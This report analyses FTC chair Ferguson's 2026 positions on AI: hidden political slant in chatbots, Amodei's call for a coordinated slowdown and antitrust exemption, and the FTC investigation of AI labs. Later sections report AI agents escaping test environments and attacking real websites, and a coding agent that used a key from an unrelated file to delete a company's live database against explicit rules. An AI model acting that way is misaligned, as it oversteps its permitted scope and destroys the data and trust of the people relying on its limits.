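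Public Knowledge and its partners cite a 2026 article by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock that offers a framework for separating a model's "viewpoint preferences" (roughly, which side it favours) from its "epistemic integrity" (roughly, how well it handles evidence). The distinction matters for the July proposal because the Commission treats ideological steering as a loss of accuracy, but a chatbot might favour one side on a question of values, such as whether liberty matters more than equality, without getting any fact wrong.

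### Why a lean does not prove intent

Neither study can show why a chatbot leans, and training can produce a left-leaning chatbot without anyone intending it. The text a chatbot learns from may lean, and much of it comes from news sites, universities and online forums whose writers don't represent the whole country. Most developers then have people compare answers and train the model towards the ones those people prefer. The three digital-rights groups quote a passage from Rozado and Tetlock saying that even a representative group of raters is likely to pass on "the prevailing norms, assumptions, and biases" of its society.

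Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a trade association, similarly says that a model's outputs reflect both its training data and its designers' choices. This explains how an unintended lean can arise, but it does not rule out a deliberate one, since a company could design its model to favour one party.

According to CyberScoop, America First Legal claims that OpenAI and Anthropic programmed a progressive slant into their models. A measured lean would fit that claim, but it would fit just as well with the slant coming from the training text. The Commission's own evidence of intent is mainly the Fox News article about an Anthropic employee that Sayyed criticised as a secondhand account.

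There is also public evidence of companies trying to reduce political slant. In its 2025 article on bias, Anthropic described training Claude to answer in a way that would not reveal it as either liberal or conservative. This is a deliberate political design choice, though a public one aimed at neutrality. The article doesn't prove that Anthropic has achieved that aim or that it has no others.

Westwood and colleagues also found that people saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. A developer can therefore reduce slant fairly easily, at least on some questions. The FTC might argue that a company that knows about a slant and leaves it in place has chosen it. State attorneys general have made a similar argument about factual errors that developers could prevent. But the Commission's definition of steering covers only training a model to have a slant, not failing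 to correct one.

To prove intent, the FTC would need evidence from inside a company, such as training instructions, staff messages, or tests from before and after a change to a model. If a model gave balanced answers until staff rewarded it for favouring one party, comparing the tests would show both the slant and its cause. Outside researchers rarely have access to such records, but the FTC can demand them.

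### What users expect

Searches turned up no poll that asked Americans whether chatbots are politically biased and broke the results down by party. Westwood and colleagues come closest, but they asked people to judge particular chatbot answers and did not ask what they had expected before reading them.

Other polling is about AI more generally. An Anthropic survey of Americans found that opinions about AI did not divide sharply by party on most questions. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Like the Quinnipiac poll that NCLC cites, the survey shows distrust but does not show whether people suspect a hidden aim.

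The results on perceived slant could support either side. If Democrats and Republicans can both see a lean, perhaps users aren't deceived about it. But the participants knew they were looking for political slant, and someone casually asking about a tax proposal may not read the answer as critically.

A better survey would ask regular users what they think a chatbot's developer is trying to achieve, without mentioning politics first. It could then tell half of them that the developer had trained the chatbot to favour one side, and ask everyone whether they would keep using it. The first answers would show what people expect, and the difference between the two halves would show whether the hidden aim affects their choice, which the deception test also requires.

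Westwood and colleagues found that Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models when the answers were more neutral. This suggests that slant affects some people's choice of product, though people who say they would use a chatbot may not actually switch to it.

### Whether a slanted chatbot changes minds

The best evidence that a hidden slant can do harm comes from an experiment in which researchers created the slant themselves. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Each used one of three versions of a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, and the third was neutral.

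The participants discussed obscure political subjects, such as an old wildlife law, on which few people have firm opinions. They also played a mayor dividing money among services such as education, welfare and public safety. People who used a slanted chatbot tended to shift their opinions toward its slant, even when that slant went against their own party. Those who said they knew more about AI shifted less.

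The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so they could show that the slant caused the change. A survey of existing users can't show this, because people may choose a chatbot that already agrees with them. The experiment closely resembles the secret steering that worries the Commission, because the participants didn't see the instructions.

But the researchers told their chatbots to be openly partisan, which is probably a stronger push than most users get from a commercial product. They also chose subjects on which people are easy to persuade. And a chatbot can change people's minds without misleading them, by using true facts and a fair argument. The experiment shows that a company could shift its users' opinions by secretly slanting a chatbot, but not that any company has done so.

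## Ferguson's September 2026 remarks and the FTC investigation

In September 2026, Ferguson said he distrusted AI companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption from competition law. He also said that people are responsible for the actions of supposedly "rogue" AI systems. On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI organisations over possible dangers to consumers. In the accounts found, Ferguson does not connect his remarks or the investigation with the July proposal.

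### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Ferguson's first remarks came a few days after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In it he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He thought AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up. According to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), he warned that without a slowdown, AI could lead a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that takes over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

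Amodei blames competition for part of the danger, writing that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks worse. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer to spend six months on safety tests. Each would lose customers by waiting if its rival rushed ahead, and could gain by rushing if its rival waited. Both therefore have a reason to rush unless they can agree to wait and check that the other is keeping its word.

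An agreement like that could break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, so Amodei asked for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slower pace.

He also wanted more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a three-part plan for the industry and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon*, the federal government could block the most advanced models under the plan if they failed independent safety tests.

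### What Ferguson said at Georgetown

Ferguson answered this pitch on 15 September at a Georgetown University event in Washington. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported for Reuters that he was expressing a personal opinion and did not directly name Anthropic. Ferguson noted that Trump would set federal AI policy, but said that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off".

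He thought the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said that this, combined with the exemption, meant "everyone should be deeply suspicious".

A barrier to entry is anything that makes it harder for a new company to compete. Suppose a law required $50 million of independent testing before anyone could release a powerful model. OpenAI or Anthropic could pay, but a start-up might give up, leaving customers with fewer companies to choose from. The established companies would still compete with one another, which normally pushes them to improve their products and keep prices down. An exemption could weaken that pressure too, for instance by letting them agree to release new models less often.

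Godoy called the remarks the first public indication of how the Trump administration viewed Amodei's request. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, which is weak evidence of the administration's view, though Zweifel-Keegan reports that Trump also rejected calls for an orchestrated slowdown. Ferguson can't grant or refuse a general exemption, which would require an act of Congress. But the FTC is one of the two main federal agencies that enforce competition law, so its chairman's suspicion matters to any company considering a deal with its rivals.

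According to the summary of Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson cast doubt on the companies' sincerity. But his argument about barriers doesn't depend on their being insincere. Even if Amodei believes what he wrote in his essay, the rules he wants could protect Anthropic from new competitors.

Critics from different political camps agreed with Ferguson. The conservative *Washington Examiner* published the comparison of AI companies to drug makers that design an approval process too expensive for makers of generics. Hanley and Rao (2026) attacked the request for an exemption in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the liberal *Washington Monthly*. The article's summary calls the request "a ruse". Karpf, who has spent years criticising technology executives' manifestos, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but asks whether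 the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Amodei had expected some of this. He wrote that Anthropic keeps advocating regulation even when people accuse it of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules for its own benefit.

### Why safety coordination may need legal permission

The legal problem predates Amodei's essay. Anthropic had earlier suggested that companies might pause AI development together and verify that everyone had stopped. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent this. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

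An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that cautious companies may avoid working together on safety, even when the law would allow it, because they fear that regulators might object. It proposes that Congress create safe harbours, which are kinds of cooperation that carry no legal risk. Another option is to copy the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. Either could be much narrower than a general exemption. Ferguson's remarks may have made that fear worse, since a careful lawyer who read them would probably advise a client not to discuss release dates with a competitor.

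A sincere safety plan might also need the combination that alarmed Ferguson. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down and nobody else had to, a less careful company could overtake them, and the public would be no safer. The three would therefore want a law that bound everyone else as well. To outsiders, their request would look much like one from companies that wanted to keep out competition.

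### Evidence that would distinguish safety from self-protection

The terms of an exemption would reveal more about the companies' motives than the request does. An exemption that covered only safety tests and pauses in training, expired after a fixed period and required a government official to attend the discussions would be of limited use to a cartel. If the companies also wanted to discuss prices, customers or the release of ordinary products, Ferguson's explanation would be much more plausible.

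It also matters whom the rules would burden. If they applied only to the few companies with the most powerful models, a start-up could ignore them until it became a serious competitor. The Washington Examiner article says the first part of Amodei's plan is to restrict open-source models, which developers release for others to download and run. Such models compete with Anthropic's paid products. Stricter rules for these models would be easier to justify if independent tests showed that the models were more dangerous than Claude, but hard to justify on safety grounds if they did no worse on the same tests.

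Companies could also show whether they would accept a slowdown without an exemption. If the government ordered every developer to wait, companies could comply without making a deal with one another. In November, Amodei (2026) moved partly in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company used a much stronger model to help build the next one. A legal waiting period would partly replace an agreement between rivals, but the testing requirements could still raise the cost of entry, so the proposal addresses only half of Ferguson's objection.

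A company's willingness to lose money would also be useful evidence. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had delayed its newest model over safety concerns in the last week of September, when no exemption protected it. One delay doesn't prove much, because a company may also hold back a product that isn't ready. Anthropic's commercial interest in a slowdown is ambiguous. Karpf points out that the company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help the leader if every company kept its current position, but hurt it if rivals had time to catch up.

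Internal company documents might be the best evidence of motive. Ferguson would have a strong case if staff had written that testing rules would drive smaller rivals out of business, and Amodei would have one if they had mostly discussed dangerous test results. Neither Ferguson's quoted remarks nor the critics' arguments include such documents. They infer a motive from who would benefit, which is a good reason to examine the request for testing rules closely but not enough to reject it.

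### "Rogue" AI and the people responsible

Ferguson spoke about AI again on 25 September at a Reuters event in Austin, this time about his own agency's work. By then, several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and attacked outside websites. People commonly said such agents had gone rogue.

Ferguson rejected that description. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes him as promising to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. In Zweifel-Keegan's fuller quotation, he doubted that anyone would ask "what do we do about the tool?" if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it". Ferguson was saying that people should answer for what happens, and that companies shouldn't avoid liability by describing software as if it were a disobedient employee.

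He also claimed that when companies had said a system escaped human control, the audit trails (records of who gave an instruction and what the system did with it) later showed that it had done what it was told. His claim and the companies' disclosures seem to contradict each other, but can both be partly true. If an engineer tells an agent to break into a practice network, and the agent finds a way out and breaks into a real one, it has followed the instruction to attack but ignored the limits on where to attack. Whether it "did what it was told" depends on whether those limits were part of the instruction and whether anyone had enforced them.

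One of Brinsa's examples is harder to reconcile with Ferguson's remarks. In April, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a problem with its login details, found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, so the audit trail in this case would show disobedience.

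Brinsa still blames people, because someone had left a key that could delete everything where the agent could access it, and the cloud provider did not ask for confirmation. Ferguson's conclusion that people are responsible can therefore be right even when his factual claim is wrong, but it doesn't identify which people. One company made the model, another built the coding agent, PocketOS decided where to use it, and the cloud provider controlled the delete command. A court would have to decide who could reasonably have prevented the loss.

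Zweifel-Keegan thinks companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what the agent was allowed to do and what limits applied. Without them, a company would struggle to show that it had been careful. However, as Brinsa notes, Ferguson's remarks are not law, and no rule or court decision yet supports them.

Ferguson did not ask for new legislation. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he wanted to try existing product liability and consumer protection law first. If those laws proved inadequate, he thought it might be time to consider new powers, but he said officials shouldn't listen only to established companies about how they want to be regulated. He made a similar argument at Georgetown. Brinsa adds that Ferguson thought the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers.

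### Ferguson's earlier position on developers

The Austin remarks sound tougher than Ferguson's record. Exactly two years earlier, as a commissioner, he had dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a developer isn't liable just because someone could use its product to deceive. The FTC later set aside its settlement with Rytr. According to Holland & Knight, the agency found that the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself or had reason to know that its customers would use the tool to break the law. Ferguson had also objected to the complaint against Snap over its chatbot.

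These positions are compatible if liability depends on who gave the instruction. A customer who asks Rytr for a fake review is responsible for the review. A developer has a weaker excuse when it instructs its own agents to practise hacking and they hack a real company. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) similarly describes Ferguson's remarks as suggesting that developers should be liable for harm when their instructions in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks.

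A case like PocketOS is less clear. The company was Anthropic's customer, directly or through the maker of the coding agent, and nobody had asked for the deletion. Under the reasoning in the Rytr dissent, the FTC would probably need to show that a developer knew its model was likely to take such actions, or had made false claims about the model's safety.

### The investigation becomes public

The *New York Post* revealed the FTC's investigation on 30 September, and the agency confirmed it the same day. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry for dangers to consumers. The official named Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and said the FTC would demand information and compel executives to testify. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly covers safety controls on AI agents,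 the handling of consumers' data, and incidents in which AI agents operated outside their test environments.

Journalists dated the start of the investigation slightly differently:

- The *New York Post* said it had been under way for months, according to the Associated Press.
- Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, wrote that the FTC launched it earlier in the year, before the OpenAI incident that caused the most alarm.
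- CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) said the agency had opened it "this summer".

A start in June or early July would fit all three, because Reuters dates the first reports of such incidents to July. The official also told Reuters that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before that OpenAI incident, and that the incident made the matter more urgent. Reuters doesn't say what the earlier concerns were.

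On 29 September, Trump met leading AI executives, who agreed to establish voluntary safety standards. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) noted that the investigation came to light one day after they signed this "self-regulatory" accord. The timing was awkward for the White House, but the FTC had started work well before the meeting, so it can't have opened the investigation in response to the accord.

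Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can act when companies break commitments like those in the accord. If a company publicly promises to test its agents in a particular way and then doesn't, the FTC could treat the promise as a deceptive claim, without needing a new AI law or the implied promise of neutrality in the July proposal.

### The October subpoenas

On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi reported for Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), an FTC spokesperson confirmed that it was looking for potential consumer protection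 violations.

The request for marketing materials makes sense if the FTC is considering a deception case. The FTC could compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew about the incidents. It could use the privacy policies in the same way to check promises about personal data. Curi does not mention any demand for information about political bias.

Curi's source said the FTC would later send demands to outside AI organisations. METR could be among them, and the FTC may want it mainly as a witness, because it tests companies' models and is likely to know things about them that the public doesn't.

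On 15 October, Curi reported that the FTC still planned to make top executives testify about their products. This is the latest account found of the investigation's progress.

### Reactions to the warning and the investigation

The conservative site Townhall agreed with Ferguson about the language. Bolt put "rogue" in quotation marks in the headline about the Austin remarks, and the summary says that accountability lies with human operators, "not the tools". The summary of Bolt's article on the investigation describes the investigation's purpose as "accountability and consumer safety".

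News agencies and general news sites focused more on the technology's dangers. Reuters called the investigation the first official US regulatory action on "rogue AI agents", a phrase Ferguson had objected to five days earlier. CBS News also personified the software, writing of agents that had "escaped testing environments". The Associated Press linked the investigation to developers' calls for a slowdown and noted that the spokesperson had confirmed the investigation but declined to say more.

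Lina Khan, Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, agrees with him on more than one might expect. In mid-September, Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reported that she had called on the government to enforce existing laws. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) describes a 1934 Supreme Court decision under which a race to the bottom can itself be illegal. The case is almost certainly *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Bro.*, in which the Court let the FTC ban companies from selling children penny sweets with a gambling element. Honest competitors had to copy the practice or lose sales.

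That precedent suggests another way to address Amodei's concern. If skipping safety tests is an unfair way to compete, the FTC could stop every company from doing it, and the companies would not need permission to make a deal. But the agency would have to prove its case in court, which could take years, and Amodei was worried about the next six to twelve months.

Khan doesn't trust Ferguson to enforce the law, though. On 4 October, in ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026), she said people should take reports of the investigation "with a huge grain of salt". She guessed the investigation might be a way for the administration to keep political leverage over the companies. She also said it "strains credulity" that a credible subpoena would come the morning after the White House entertained the same executives.

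The FTC sent its subpoenas ten days later, so Khan's prediction now looks too pessimistic. Her suspicion about leverage is harder to test, because an administration that wanted leverage might also send long subpoenas. There are reasons to worry about the FTC's independence. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, reported that Democratic senators had pressed Ferguson about it in April, after Trump fired the agency's Democratic commissioners. By October, Ferguson was also co-chairing Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, according to Curi, so he was investigating AI companies while helping to lead the president's policy towards them. The outcome should make it clearer who is right. Khan's explanation would be hard to dismiss if the FTC dropped the matter after a company did the White House a favour.

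Khan and Ferguson also have different kinds of cases in mind. Khan recalled that under her leadership, the FTC sued companies with inadequate security. The agency can treat careless security as an unfair practice even if the company never made a false promise. Ferguson has usually been more comfortable with cases about false claims, and he supported the case against DoNotPay on the same day he dissented in the Rytr case.

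### How this fits with the July proposal

In July, Ferguson proposed to extend the FTC's power over AI companies by treating undisclosed ideological aims as deception. In September, he opposed regulation that some of the same companies had requested. These positions are consistent if he mainly wants the FTC to enforce existing law and doesn't want companies or states to write new rules. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that Ferguson made a similar argument to lawmakers in April, when he promised to pursue deceptive AI claims and fraud under the FTC's current authority.

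The July proposal fits Ferguson's remarks less well on barriers to entry. Companies would probably need lawyers to meet its disclosure standard, and OpenAI can afford them more easily than a start-up can. Ferguson objected to this same advantage at Georgetown. A new competitor would face the same legal costs even if, as Ferguson could argue, the large companies did not ask for this policy.

Ferguson's role in the Super Intelligence Force is also hard to reconcile with his statement that it wasn't the time for new laws. Curi reports that in October, less than two weeks after that statement, the force announced an industry-wide mandate for AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. The mandate may rest on existing powers, but companies would still have a new obligation.

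The July proposal would also be of little use in most cases about agents, because it is limited to deliberate, hidden steering. When an agent leaves its test environment, the developer usually did not intend it, and the agent's politics are irrelevant. The FTC would need to show either that the company made false claims about safety or that its carelessness was unfair to consumers. The proposal covers neither in any detail, so it offers Anthropic and OpenAI little guidance on answering their subpoenas.
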